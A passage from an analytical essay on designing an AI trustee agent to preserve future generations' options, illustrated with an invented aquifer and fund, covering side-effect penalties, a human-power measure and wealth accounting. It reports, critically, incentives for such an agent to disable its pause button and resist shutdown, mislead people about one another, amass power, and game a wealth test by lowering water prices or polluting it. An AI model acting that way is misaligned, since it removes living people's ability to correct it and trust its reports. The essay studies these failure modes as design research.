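Here $s$ is a possible later taste, $\pi(s)$ is its weight, and $u_s(x)$ is what item $x$ is worth to someone with that taste. The formula takes the value of the best item on the menu for each taste, then averages these values using the weights. If the two "tastes" are needing the water and not needing it, a menu with only "keep" is worth 12, one with only "drain later" is worth 14, and one with both is worth 21.8.

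The theorem starts with a person's choices between menus and derives tastes that would explain them. Nobody can observe future people choosing between menus, so an agent's designers would have to supply the tastes and weights themselves. To do that, they would need to know what people will want later, which the welfare formula also requires. The alternative is to protect the menu without assigning values to the options on it.

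Edith Brown Weiss, an international lawyer, argued in her 1989 book *In Fairness to Future Generations* that each generation has a duty to conserve the diversity of natural and cultural resources, so that it does not unduly restrict the options later people have for solving their problems and satisfying their own values. She also proposed duties to conserve the quality of the planet and fair access to it. The duty to conserve diversity is a constraint, and it is appealing because it lets later people judge what is valuable. But applying it depends on what counts as "unduly" restricting their options. Pumping out half of an aquifer removes some options and creates others, and the duty doesn't settle whether the exchange is acceptable.

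### Penalising an agent that closes off options

To follow such a duty, an agent needs a measure of lost options that it can compute. The closest work concerns side effects, the damage an AI agent does because its designers didn't think to forbid it, such as breaking a vase that stands on the shortest route across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward, the number it learns to maximise:

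$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

The term $d$ measures how far the actual state of the world, $s$, has moved from a baseline state, $s'$, and $\beta$ sets how much that matters.

A simple choice for $d$ is whether the agent could still return to the baseline. Any irreversible step, however small, raises this measure to its maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred. Strictly forbidding irreversible steps is no better, because it would rule out ordinary tasks such as making an omelette.

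Relative reachability asks instead how many states the agent has put out of reach:

$$d(s;s')=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{z}\max\{0,\;R(s';z)-R(s;z)\}$$

The sum runs over all $n$ possible states $z$. $R(x;y)$ is 1 if the world is already in state $y$, decreases as the number of steps needed to get from $x$ to $y$ grows, and is 0 if $y$ can't be reached from $x$. The formula averages the losses over all states and ignores gains. Suppose the only possible states are an aquifer with 0, 25 or 50 units of water, the baseline is a full aquifer, and the number of steps doesn't matter. Pumping out half the water makes one of the three states unreachable, for a penalty of 1/3. Draining the aquifer makes two unreachable, for a penalty of 2/3. The simpler measure gives both the maximum penalty of 1.

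The baseline causes more problems than the formula. If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, the agent has a reason to stop anyone from changing anything. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, where such an agent takes a dish off the belt before a hungry customer can eat it. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may put it back afterwards, so that the vase breaks as it would have anyway. Their remedy is to compare each action with doing nothing at that step, and to project both forward to catch delayed effects.

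Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalises any change in its ability to pursue them:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do on auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. Turner and colleagues generated the goals at random. In their small grid worlds, five goals were enough to stop the agent from causing avoidable damage, because wedging a crate in a corner or breaking equipment makes most goals harder to achieve.

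The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that expects its operators to switch it off can preserve its ability to pursue its goals by hiding from them, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. But the same rule penalizes a useful new ability as much as an equal loss.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by adjusting $\lambda$ while the agent runs, and derives guarantees on how often bad outcomes occur in the long run. This adjustment depends on knowing which outcomes were bad, and a trustee agent may not find out in time.

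Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave the approach a clearer rationale. Side effects matter because people may later want something else done in the same place. When the current task ends, the agent therefore receives an extra reward for how well it could carry out possible future tasks:

$$r_{aux}(s)=\beta\sum_i F(i)\,V_i(s)$$

$F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, and $V_i(s)$ is how well the agent could do it from state $s$. The grid-world experiments used the same probability of being the next goal for every state, reachable or not. A better choice of $F$ was left to later work.

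Without a baseline, this reward also makes an agent take the sushi, since a future task might involve it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the outcome with a baseline state $s'$, which a default policy such as doing nothing would produce. In a world without chance, they replace $V_i(s)$ with the smaller of $V_i(s)$ and $V_i(s')$, so the agent gets no credit for keeping a task possible that would have become impossible anyway. With this change, the agent left the sushi alone and avoided needless damage in the small tests. When a neural network approximated the reward, the agent caused about one side effect per episode on the hardest puzzle, compared with three for an agent without the reward.

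That filter defeats the purpose of a trustee agent. Suppose the region would choose Drain and spend without the agent. Then any task that needs the water is impossible by default, so the smaller of the two values is zero whatever the agent does, and the agent has no reason to object to the draining. Without the filter, the agent has a reason to defend the water against everyone, including the generation 2 people it was saving the water for. To avoid both problems, designers would have to define a baseline that treats later people's choices as legitimate but lets the agent challenge present people's choices.

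### Measuring people's power

All these methods protect the agent's own ability to reach states or perform tasks. Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the independent researcher Ram Potham measure people's abilities instead. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents a first version of their measure. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) rebuilds it from axioms, which are conditions that any reasonable measure should meet. The formulas below come from the 2026 paper.

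**A person's ability to attain one goal.** A goal $g$ is any set of states of the world that someone might want, such as all those in which the aquifer is at least half full. If the world is in one of those states, person $h$ has attained the goal and the score is 1. If the process has ended without it, the score is 0. Otherwise

$$C_h^{g}(s)=\gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_h^{g}(s')\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$, a little below 1, makes goals count for less the longer they take to reach. The result is the discounted probability that $h$ would attain $g$ if $h$ were trying to. The agent therefore needs a model of how people behave when they pursue a given goal, including their mistakes, habits and expectations of one another. It needs no opinion about which goal anyone has. The axioms here require, for example, that the score depend only on what would probably happen and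 be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach. They leave several formulas possible, and Heitzig and Potham openly choose the simplest.

**One person's power.** The agent adds up the scores over all possible goals:

$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

Power is measured in bits, so someone who can be sure of attaining any one of eight goals has $\log_2 8=3$ bits. The logarithm follows from the requirement that a person's power in two unconnected parts of life should add up. The neutrality axiom makes every goal count equally, whatever its content. Another axiom requires power to be higher when a person's abilities are reliable, so the exponent $\zeta$ on the probability of attaining each goal must exceed 1. Heitzig and Potham favour 2. A choice between two certain outcomes then gives 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, which lets the person attain each of four outcomes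 with probability one half, gives $\log_2(4\times\tfrac14)=0$ bits.

**Everyone's power at one moment.** The third formula combines individuals:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_{h}2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

People with little power dominate this sum, and someone with unlimited power adds nothing to it. Adding anyone else lowers $P$, which matters when the agent's choices determine who will exist. Heitzig and Potham derive the form from an axiom that favours moving power from the strong to the weak. It also follows from an axiom that some losses are so large that no gain to an equally powerful person can make up for them.

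If two people have 1 bit of power each and $\xi=1$, the sum inside the logarithm is ½ + ½ = 1. If one of them loses that bit, their term alone becomes 1, so no increase in the other's power can bring the sum back down to 1. With $\xi=2$, even three others with 1 bit each cannot make up for the loss, however much they gain. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that critics may find this extreme, but defend it as a form of minimal individual rights.

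**Power over time and under uncertainty.** The agent's long-term score is

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}$$

A higher $\eta$ penalises uneven power over time. With $\eta=1$ and equal weights, an aggregate of 3 bits in each of two periods scores higher than 4 bits in one and 2 in the other. A higher $\rho$ makes the agent more averse to uncertainty. The factor $\gamma_r$ must be below 1, because one of the axioms is that moving power to an earlier date is an improvement. This is the axiom to question for an agent that protects future people, because it amounts to time preference applied to power. The 2025 experiment used 0.99 per step, and if a step were a year, power sixty years away would get about 55% of the weight of power today.

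**The agent's choices.** The agent picks actions with a higher expected score more often, without always picking the best:

$$\pi_r(a\mid s)\propto\Big(\mathbb{E}\,2^{-L(s')}\Big)^{-\beta_r}$$

The agent optimises harder as $\beta_r$ increases. Heitzig and Potham keep $\beta_r$ finite because their measure of power will almost certainly miss something important. Taylor's quantilizer addresses the same concern.

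They also suggest using the measure as a constraint. An agent could work for its present principal but take an action only if the expected long-term score would be at least as high as if aggregate power stayed at its current level forever. This resembles the less demanding version of Thompson's theory, with power in place of democratic capacity. A stricter rule that the score must never fall may leave the agent with no permitted action.

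The measure works better for individuals than for regions. One resident among a million can hardly decide what happens to an aquifer, so the choice between keeping and draining it barely changes anyone's $I_h$. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could score the goals that groups can attain together, but their formulas don't do this. Most of what one generation leaves to the next affects goals of this kind.

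### What a power-maximising agent would do

In the simple situations that Heitzig and Potham analyse, the agent limits how many options it offers people, because people choose worse from long menus. The best number is about $(e^{\beta_h}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta_h$ measures how reliably a person picks what they want. This gives 19 options when $\beta_h=3$ and $\zeta=2$. The agent also asks people to confirm irreversible orders. With a 10% error rate and a discount factor of $\gamma_h=0.99$, asking once raises the discounted chance that they get what they meant from 0.89 to 0.96, and asking again lowers it slightly. The agent divides a resource equally between two people unless concentrating the resource raises power steeply.

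Another prediction is that the agent will make binding commitments, because people can plan better if they know how it will react. This would be useful in a trustee. For example, an agent that committed to releasing water to generation 2 on fixed conditions would let people build farms and towns around the promise.

Heitzig and Potham also list incentives that may be unwelcome:

- The agent might mislead people about one another's behaviour if accurate beliefs would lead them into a bad outcome. It could, for instance, tell every farmer that the others are saving water.
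- It might prevent people from destroying it, and sometimes from pausing it.
- It might gain more power for itself than it gives to people, for example through research that only it can understand.
- It might move power from some people, or some periods, to others.

The agent's refusal to be paused is the most worrying problem for a trustee. In one case, a person has 100 bits of power with the agent's help and 90 without it. The agent leaves its pause button working only if the chance that the person will press it is below about 1 in 11 at each step, and it usually disables the button that would destroy it. The more it believes it contributes, the less willing it is to stop. An agent convinced that it protects millions of unborn people would therefore resist being stopped by living people, who are the only ones able to correct it.

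They add that these effects occur only when they raise aggregate power, so it is unclear whether they are undesirable. That defence holds only if the measure is right, and people most need to be able to pause the agent when the measure is wrong. Their suggestion for reducing dependence is more useful. The agent could plan as if it had a small chance of breaking down or turning harmful, and so avoid arrangements that would collapse without it.

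The experimental evidence is slight. Heitzig and Potham trained the 2025 version in a grid world with one robot and one simulated human behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way without being told where the human wanted to go. The 2026 paper is theoretical, with proofs and small worked cases but no large-scale tests, and it leaves estimating the measure in complex settings to later work. Neither paper tests an agent whose actions affect a later generation.

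### How to count the options

Measuring options requires a list of them, and the ranking of the region's policies depends on the list. Suppose later people can lower the aquifer but never refill it, and only the levels 0, 25 and 50 units are worth distinguishing. Suppose they can also spend the remaining fund on projects that cost 30 billion dollars each, and that doing no projects counts as an option. Each policy then leaves them the following options.

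| Policy | Water levels still reachable | Numbers of projects they could choose | Combinations of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save hard | 1 | **8** | 8 |
| Drain and invest | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Pump half | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Keep | **3** | 4 | **12** |
| Drain and spend | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Keep scores highest on water and on combinations, and Save hard scores highest on projects. These results depend on the units, even though the region is the same in each case. If only a full and an empty aquifer counted as different, Keep and Save hard would tie at 8 combinations. If every 10 units of water counted as a separate level, Keep would lead by 24 to 8.

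Heitzig and Potham recognise the problem that some goals come in many more variations than others, and each variation adds to the count. They consider treating every possible state as a goal, which avoids the need for a separate list. The count then depends on how finely the agent's model divides the world into states. They include the model's level of detail among the design decisions that could produce convenient but false results.

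The choice of goals matters in the region. Turner and colleagues succeeded with random goals because most goals in their grid worlds required the same things. In the region, Keep leaves the most water but half as much money as Save hard, so a sample with many water goals would favour Keep, and one with many spending goals would favour Save hard.

Counting all the ways people can affect the world, including those that serve no goal, can go even further wrong. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) examines "empowerment", an older measure of how much a person's actions can influence later states. In its example, a person has four possible goals, and an assistant can either let the person work a panel of seven switches that serve none of the goals or let the person move towards the goals.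 Over three steps, the panel scores 9 bits and the help scores 3.7, though the person can attain any of the four goals with the help and none with the panel. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids this mistake because it counts only the goals on its list. But Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't claim that any of the measures they compare is a safe objective by itself, and they note that a goal-based objective can be gamed through the choice of its goals.

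We can make some comparisons without counting options, because by Kreps's principle a menu is at least as good as any menu it contains. Every other policy leaves a menu that contains the one left by Drain and spend (no water and 90 billion dollars), so anyone who cares only about later options can reject Drain and spend. For the same reason, Save hard is at least as good as Drain and invest. Save hard, Pump half and Keep remain unranked, because each leaves more of one thing and less of another. To rank them, designers would have to say how much people will want water compared with money, which brings back the weights $\pi(s)$ and $u_s$ in Kreps's formula.

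### When more options are not better

A technology that lets a small group make a new pathogen adds to what people can do, so simply counting options would make it look like an improvement. Heitzig and Potham's agent would take into account that victims lose power, so it would hesitate to give people the means to harm others. How much it hesitates depends on its parameters and the probability of harm. Suppose everyone can attain 12 goals with certainty, and a technology would add a thirteenth but might leave everyone with only one. With $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ all set to 1 and a single period to consider, the agent accepts the technology if the chance of that disaster is below 1 in 144, or about 0.7%. It would therefore accept a 0.5% risk of disaster for one more option, which many people would refuse. Designers can raise $\rho$ to make the agent more cautious, or take harmful goals off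 the list, but then they are judging which options are worth having.

An agent that tries to keep every option open also rules out useful commitments. A railway fixes where towns will grow, and eradicating a disease removes it permanently. Sometimes people want fewer options for their own sake. A region might bind itself never to pump groundwater below a certain level because it expects a later government, facing an election, to be tempted to do so. Kreps's principle can't account for this preference, since under it an extra option never does harm. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended Kreps's model so that a person can prefer commitment in some circumstances. An agent built on that version could support a treaty or a protected reserve, but its designers would have to specify when restricting later people's choices helps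 them. This is harder to judge when one generation restricts another than when people bind themselves.

Keeping options open also loses some value every year. In the first example, waiting a generation lowers the value of draining from 20 to 14, and the delay is worthwhile only because someone eventually uses what was learned. If every generation waited for better information and left the decision to the next, the region would keep losing value and never benefit from waiting.

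Finally, an option is of little use to people who lack the means to use it. The philosopher and economist Amartya Sen argued that what matters is what people are actually able to do and be, and Heitzig and Potham built their measure on this idea. If a person lacks the money or health to pursue a goal, $C_h^g$ is low or zero, even if no law or natural obstacle stands in the way. A simple count of resources doesn't reflect this. In the region, suppose that later people must spend 80 billion dollars on wells and pipes before they can lower the aquifer at all. Under Keep, they could leave the water alone and choose among 4 possible numbers of projects, or they could pay for the wells, bring the aquifer down to either of the two lower levels, and have too little money left for any project. That makes 6 combinations instead of 12. Pump half falls from 10 to 7, while Save hard stays at 8 and moves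 from last of the three to first.

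## Keeping total wealth from falling: weak sustainability

Designers can put a price on water to set how much money makes up for a lost unit, which counting options does not do. They can then add the water's value to the fund's and require that the total never fall. Economists call this requirement weak sustainability. It lets the agent run down any single stock, as long as the others grow by at least as much in value.

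### Investing the rent

In 1974 the American economist Robert Solow showed that an economy that depends on an exhaustible resource such as oil could keep consumption constant forever if machines and buildings could replace the resource easily enough. In 1977 the Canadian economist John Hartwick showed that, to do this, the economy must invest the whole rent from the resource, meaning the income from selling it minus the cost of extraction, and may consume everything else it produces.

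To prove this, let output $F(K,R)$ depend on produced capital $K$ and on the amount $R$ of the resource that people use each year, and suppose that extraction costs nothing. $F_K$ is the return on one more unit of capital. $F_R$ is what one more unit of the resource adds to output, which is also the resource's price. A dot marks a rate of change over time.

1. Consumption is output minus investment, $C=F(K,R)-\dot K$. The Hartwick rule sets investment equal to rent, $\dot K=F_R R$.
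2. If owners extract the resource efficiently, its price rises at the rate of return on capital, $\dot F_R=F_K F_R$. Otherwise they would gain by selling sooner and investing the money, or by waiting.
3. Investment therefore changes at the rate $\ddot K=F_K F_R R+F_R\dot R$.
4. Output changes at the rate $F_K\dot K+F_R\dot R$. Because $\dot K=F_R R$, this equals the change in investment, so consumption stays the same.

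This shows that consumption stays level while people follow the rule, but they may not be able to follow it for ever. Suppose output is $K^aR^b$, where $K$ is capital, $R$ is the amount of the resource used, and $a$ and $b$ are their shares of income. As the resource dwindles, capital has to keep growing to hold output steady. Doing this for ever takes a finite amount of the resource only if $a$ is larger than $b$. If capital earns 30% of income and the resource earns 5%, a 12% increase in capital makes up for halving the use of the resource. If the resource earned 40%, halving its use would take two and a half times as much capital, and no finite stock would last.

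Replacing resources with capital may also be harder than this formula allows. If each barrel can support only a limited amount of output, however many machines people add, a finite stock of oil supports a finite total of output, and consumption must eventually fall towards zero. Wear and tear causes a similar problem, because if a fixed share of capital wears out each year, an ever-growing capital stock needs ever more replacement, and only technical progress can supply the output for it. Population growth divides the same output among more people. In such an economy, an agent could follow the Hartwick rule, investing every dollar of rent, and still leave later people unable to live as well as earlier ones.

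### Total wealth and genuine savings

Economists later extended the rule from one resource to everything that supports people's lives. Total wealth, also called inclusive or comprehensive wealth, is the value of produced capital (machines, buildings, roads), human capital (skills and health) and natural capital (forests, fish, minerals, water) taken together. Genuine savings is the change in these stocks over a period, valued at given prices:

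$$W=\sum_i p_iK_i,\qquad GS=\sum_i p_i\,\Delta K_i$$

$K_i$ is the quantity of stock $i$, and $V$ is the discounted welfare of everyone from now on. The shadow price $p_i=\partial V/\partial K_i$ is the effect on $V$ of one more unit of the stock. For small changes, genuine savings is therefore the change in $V$ that results from running stocks down or building them up. $V$ can also rise without any change in stocks, for instance when technology improves, and careful versions of the formula add a term for this.

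The agent must keep genuine savings from going negative. This is a constraint in the sense of the first section, since total wealth must not fall below its present level.

### Running the test on real accounts

The most complete wealth accounts are in the World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations* (2024), which covers 151 countries from 1995 to 2020. An agent that copied its method would first measure physical quantities, such as hectares of farmland, barrels of oil and workers adjusted for schooling, and then value each stock. It would value machines by adding up past investment and subtracting depreciation. It would value oil by forecasting the rent until the reserves run out, farmland and fisheries by forecasting 100 years of rent, and human capital by estimating the earnings today's workers can expect over their lives. The World Bank discounts all future income at 4% a year and assumes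 that rents stay at their current level.

The last step combines the quantities in an index:

$$\frac{W_t}{W_{t-1}}=\prod_i\left(\frac{K_{i,t}}{K_{i,t-1}}\right)^{\theta_i}$$

The weight $\theta_i$ is stock $i$'s share of total value, averaged over the two years. If human capital makes up 60% of wealth, 1% more of it raises the index by about 0.6%. Dividing by population gives real wealth per head. (What an agent should do when its own choices change the population is a separate problem.)

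Between 1995 and 2020, world wealth per head rose by 21% while gross domestic product (GDP) per head rose by about 50%. Produced capital per head grew by 47% and human capital by 9%. Renewable natural capital, such as farmland, forests and fish, fell by more than 20%, and fish stocks alone by more than 45%. These losses hardly affect total wealth because renewable natural capital makes up only 6% of it. Wealth per head fell or stagnated in 27 countries, most of them poor.

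The World Bank gives two figures for the share of countries whose GDP per head grew while their wealth per head fell, 15% in one chapter and more than 25% in another. The second figure is hard to reconcile with the 27 countries, which make up only 18% of the sample.

UNEP's *Inclusive Wealth Report 2023* (2023) and its earlier editions give the United Nations' own estimates, which differ from the World Bank's in the assets they include and how they value them. IISD's *Comprehensive Wealth Data* (2022) describes a launch event in December 2022 at which a speaker said that natural capital had fallen by 28% over recent decades, and by half per head, while produced and human capital had risen.

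Ordinary national accounts are moving in the same direction. The UN Statistical Commission adopted a revised System of National Accounts, the international standard behind GDP, in March 2025, according to a guidance note from the United Nations (2025). The OECD's *Measuring Natural Resources in the National Accounts* explains that the new standard treats the depletion of natural resources as a cost of production. Countries will subtract depletion when they calculate net domestic product, net national income and net savings, so a country that sells its minerals and spends the money will no longer look as if it were just earning an income.

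Water is the gap that matters most for the invented region. The World Bank leaves it out as a separate asset because few places have markets in water rights and the value of farmland and hydropower already includes part of the water's value. In March 2026, a United Nations (2026) paper for the update of the environmental accounts proposed postponing recommendations on measuring water depletion in money. For now, an agent that relied on official accounts would count the region's fund but would not count its aquifer separately.

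### Whether genuine savings has predicted consumption

If the theory is right and the accounts are good, countries with higher genuine savings should see consumption rise more afterwards. Susana Ferreira and Jeffrey Vincent first tested this on the World Bank's figures in *Genuine Savings* (2005). They compared each country's net investment with the difference between its average later consumption and its initial consumption. The figures fitted only weak versions of the theory, and only in developing countries. A simple statistical model based on past consumption predicted later consumption better than any measure of net investment did.

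Ferreira, Hamilton and Vincent (2008), in *Comprehensive Wealth and Future Consumption*, got a more encouraging result. They used data on 64 developing countries from 1970 to 1982 to check which adjustments made savings a better signal of later consumption. Subtracting the depletion of natural resources improved the relation significantly, and they conclude that genuine savings is a usable signal only if it includes that adjustment. They could not say with confidence that adjusting for population growth helped, because the estimates of capital stocks were too poor.

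The theory fits longer records better. British data going back to 1765 are broadly consistent with it over horizons of up to 100 years, although the results depend on the discount rate and an allowance for technological progress. *Tracing sustainability in the long run* (McLaughlin, Ducoing and Oxley, 2024) has since provided estimates for 25 countries from 1850 to 2018, which will allow more tests of this kind. According to the review *Genuine Savings and Sustainability* (2015), the indicator's record as a predictor varies.

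The simple forecasting model's success matters less to a trustee agent than it first seems, because all five of the region's policies start from the same past and would get the same forecast from past consumption. An agent needs a measure that changes with its choices, as genuine savings does. But the tests only cover whether countries that saved more did better on average over some decades. An agent that relies on genuine savings to approve draining one aquifer needs the measure to be reliable for a single decision, which is a much stronger requirement.

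### The case at different water prices

Water prices are in billions of dollars per unit. At a price of 1, the region starts with a fund of 100 and water worth 50, so its total wealth is 150. The table compares this with what each policy leaves at the end.

| Policy | Change in the fund (billion dollars) | Water used (units) | Genuine savings at a price of 1 | Highest price at which the policy passes |
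|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save hard | +110 | 50 | +60 | 2.2 |
| Drain and invest | +65 | 50 | +15 | 1.3 |
| Pump half | +30 | 25 | +5 | 1.2 |
| Keep | +5 | 0 | +5 | any |
| Drain and spend | −10 | 50 | −60 | none |

Drain and spend is the only policy that fails at a price of 1 billion dollars per unit of water, and it fails at every other price too because it shrinks both stocks. Keep passes at every price because it shrinks neither. For the other policies, the highest acceptable price is the growth of the fund divided by the water used. Save hard adds 110 billion dollars to the fund and uses 50 units of water, so its highest acceptable price is 2.2 billion dollars per unit.

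Pump half leaves half the water in the ground, but it fails at a lower price than Drain and invest because it adds slightly less to the fund for each unit of water it uses. At a price of 1.25, the agent would forbid the region to pump half the aquifer but allow it to pump all of it, because only Drain and invest replaces the value it uses up. This result is consistent with the rule, but it will surprise anyone who expects a sustainability rule to favour the policy that conserves more.

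The table also shows only the final stocks. Wealth could fall and recover before then, so an agent should repeat the test each time one generation hands over to the next.

### Where the prices come from

The wealth test compares stocks that exist now with stocks that will exist soon, but the agent still has to forecast far into the future to value them. A stock's shadow price is the effect of an additional unit on all later welfare. To value a unit of water, for example, the agent has to know who will use it, what for, how rich they will be and how much their welfare counts.

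Suppose a unit of water left in the ground would be worth 10 billion dollars to generation 3, sixty years from now. Discounted at the World Bank's 4%, it is worth 0.95 billion dollars today, and every policy except Drain and spend passes. At 2%, which most of the experts surveyed by Drupp and colleagues find acceptable, it is worth 3.05 billion dollars, and only Keep passes. As in the welfare formula, the designers' choice of discount rate decides the outcome, though less visibly here.

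The same choice affects the world accounts. When the World Bank tried a lower rate for renewable natural capital, starting from 2%, nature's share of wealth roughly doubled and the growth in wealth per head since 1995 fell from 21.4% to 17.7%. *Saving or Investing for the Future* (McGrath, McLaughlin and Hanley, 2025) examined how such choices affect genuine savings in 33 countries and two international datasets, and its subtitle gives the conclusion that "methodology matters in inclusive wealth accounting".

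Market prices already include buyers' and sellers' forecasts, but they reflect only the interests of people who can trade, and most aquifers have no market. The OECD also warns that national accounts measure a stock's exchange value, meaning what it would sell for, and that this differs fundamentally from its value for welfare. An agent that uses market prices in the formula is therefore testing whether the region could sell its assets for as much as before, which may not be what later people care about.

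The test does need less information than the welfare formula in one respect, because an agent only has to know whether the price of water is above or below the break-even price in the table. It can report that Drain and invest replaces the water's value if a unit is worth less than 1.3 billion dollars, and leave living people to debate whether it is. The report is most useful when all the plausible prices are on the same side of the break-even price.

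### Large losses

A shadow price is the value of one more unit, and it holds only for small changes. The first water a region pumps may be surplus, but the last may be a town's only drinking water.

Suppose the price of water rises in a straight line from 1 billion dollars per unit when the aquifer is full to 3 billion when it is empty. Draining all 50 units, at an average price of 2 billion, then loses 100 billion dollars of wealth instead of 50 billion. The drain-and-invest plan adds only 65 billion to the fund, so it fails. The pump-half plan loses 25 units at an average price of 1.5 billion, or 37.5 billion in total, and also fails. The save-hard plan still passes, but by 10 billion instead of 60 billion. An agent that valued all the water at the starting price would have approved all three plans.

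Averaging the prices before and after a change corrects the error if the price rises in a straight line, and the World Bank's index does something similar every year. The correction is less accurate when the price curves sharply, as it will for a stock that people need and can't easily replace. The index also fails when a stock reaches zero, because it multiplies ratios together and one of them is then zero. The region would appear to have no wealth even with 210 billion dollars in its fund. Statisticians would have to treat such a case separately, as would the designers of an agent that may empty an aquifer.

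### Passing the test by changing prices

An agent that affects prices can raise measured wealth without adding to any capital stock. If it measures wealth by adding up market values, it could meet the objective by bidding up the shares that its own fund holds.

Genuine savings closes this loophole because its formula counts changes in quantities and ignores gains in price. In an example from the World Bank's methods annex, the market value of an imaginary country's farmland and oil rises from 71 billion dollars in 1995 to 252 billion in 2020. The quantity index falls by almost 5% over the same years, because the country has pumped more oil than its extra farmland makes up for.

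Prices still set the weights. Drain and invest fails if a unit of water is worth 1.5, but passes if the price falls below 1.3. The agent could lower the price by choosing a higher discount rate, persuading residents to stop caring about the springs that the aquifer feeds, or even letting farm chemicals seep into the water. The polluted aquifer would still hold 50 units, and the World Bank acknowledges that its measures of natural stocks mostly miss changes in quality. Because the polluted water would have a low price, draining it would count as a small loss. As with the welfare measure, an agent that searches widely for plans that pass will tend to find such gaps.

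Designers can reduce the problem by having an outside body set the prices before the agent proposes anything, and by counting polluted water as a loss of clean water. Fixed prices become outdated, though. If a drought made water much scarcer, an agent using the old price would approve too much pumping. The outside body would have to revise prices from time to time and separate changes the agent caused from other changes.

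### A floor, or a rule for spending

Passing the test is only a minimum requirement. At a price of 1, four of the five policies pass, so an agent that manages the fund still has to choose among them. Telling the agent to maximize wealth would be a poor way to make that choice. At any price below 2.1 it would pick Save hard, which leaves the most wealth because it requires the greatest sacrifice from people alive now.

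Managers of real funds often follow a narrower rule that does give an amount. They spend only the expected real return, meaning the return after inflation. Norway has used a version of this rule for its oil fund since 2001. The state puts its oil income into the fund, and over time the government's budget may draw the expected real return, which the government first estimated at 4% and lowered to 3% in 2017. This is close to the Hartwick rule in practice, since oil under the sea becomes shares and bonds whose income later Norwegians can also spend. If the region's 100 billion dollar fund earned 3% after inflation, the agent could pay out 3 billion dollars a year, or 3 thousand dollars per person, and expect the fund to keep its value.

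The spending rule needs no shadow prices, and anyone can check whether the agent has followed it, but it depends on a good estimate of the return. An agent that spent 4% a year while the fund earned 3% would have only 55% of the fund left after sixty years. Even when the estimated average is correct, the fund can shrink because returns vary. If the fund earns 3% on average, with typical yearly swings of 10 percentage points, and the agent always spends 3% of the fund's current value, the expected value stays at 100 billion. But a few very lucky outcomes raise that average, and the median outcome after sixty years is about 74 billion. The agent would have to spend about half a percentage point less each year to keep the median level.

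The rule also protects nothing outside the fund. Of the five policies, only Drain and spend shrinks the fund, so the other four would satisfy a requirement to keep the 100 billion intact, however much the water is worth. The agent could add the proceeds of water sales to the sum it must preserve, as Norway does with oil, but those proceeds reflect what today's buyers pay, and the people who will need the water in sixty years are not among those buyers.

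## Keeping particular natural stocks intact: strong sustainability

The wealth test lets the region empty its aquifer if the fund grows enough to cover the water's price. Strong sustainability forbids this because it requires that certain natural stocks not fall, whatever else people build up. It rests on the claim that nothing people make can replace those stocks. An agent with this objective needs a list of protected stocks, a physical measure and a minimum level for each, and a forecast of how each action will affect them. It does not need a price for water or a discount rate.

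### What the rule protects

People who accept the claim disagree about how much of nature it covers. The broadest version forbids any decline in natural capital as a whole. An agent could then let forests shrink while fish stocks recovered, but it would need prices to combine the two, so it would face the same pricing problems as the wealth test. The result also depends on whether the agent measures natural capital in total or per head. The World Bank reports a fall in renewable natural capital per head, but world population grew by more than a third over the same years, so the total may have risen.

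A narrower version covers only critical natural capital, the stocks that provide something people need and that no other kind of capital can provide. The ozone layer is an example, because no machine could shield the whole planet from ultraviolet radiation. A plantation grown for timber is not critical, so the agent could treat it like any other asset in the wealth accounts.

The American economist Herman Daly turned the idea into rules for everyday use in 1990:

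- Harvest a renewable resource no faster than it grows back.
- Release waste no faster than the environment can absorb it.
- Use up a non-renewable resource no faster than people develop a renewable substitute for it.

The last rule permits some depletion. It resembles the Hartwick rule, except that the investment has to provide what the resource provided. If the region's aquifer never refills, Daly's rule would let people pump it only while they built something like a solar-powered desalination plant, and putting the money into shares would not count.

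The safe minimum standard is less strict. It requires society to keep a stock above the level at which its decline becomes irreversible, unless the cost of doing so is unacceptably high. Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed it in 1952, and Richard Bishop developed it in 1978 for endangered species. An agent following the standard protects the stock by default, and those who want to deplete it have to show that protecting it costs too much.

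Bishop supported the standard with an argument about worst cases. Suppose saving a species costs 20, and losing it would leave people exposed to an epidemic that does 40 of damage. The worst result of saving the species is a loss of 20, and the worst result of letting it die is a loss of 40, so a cautious society saves it. Richard Ready and Bishop showed in 1991 that the argument can reverse. If the species might instead yield a discovery worth 40, the worst result of saving it is still a loss of 20, but a society that lets it die only misses a gain, so the same caution favours letting it die. The standard therefore depends on a separate judgement that irreversible losses deserve special weight.

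### How far money can replace water

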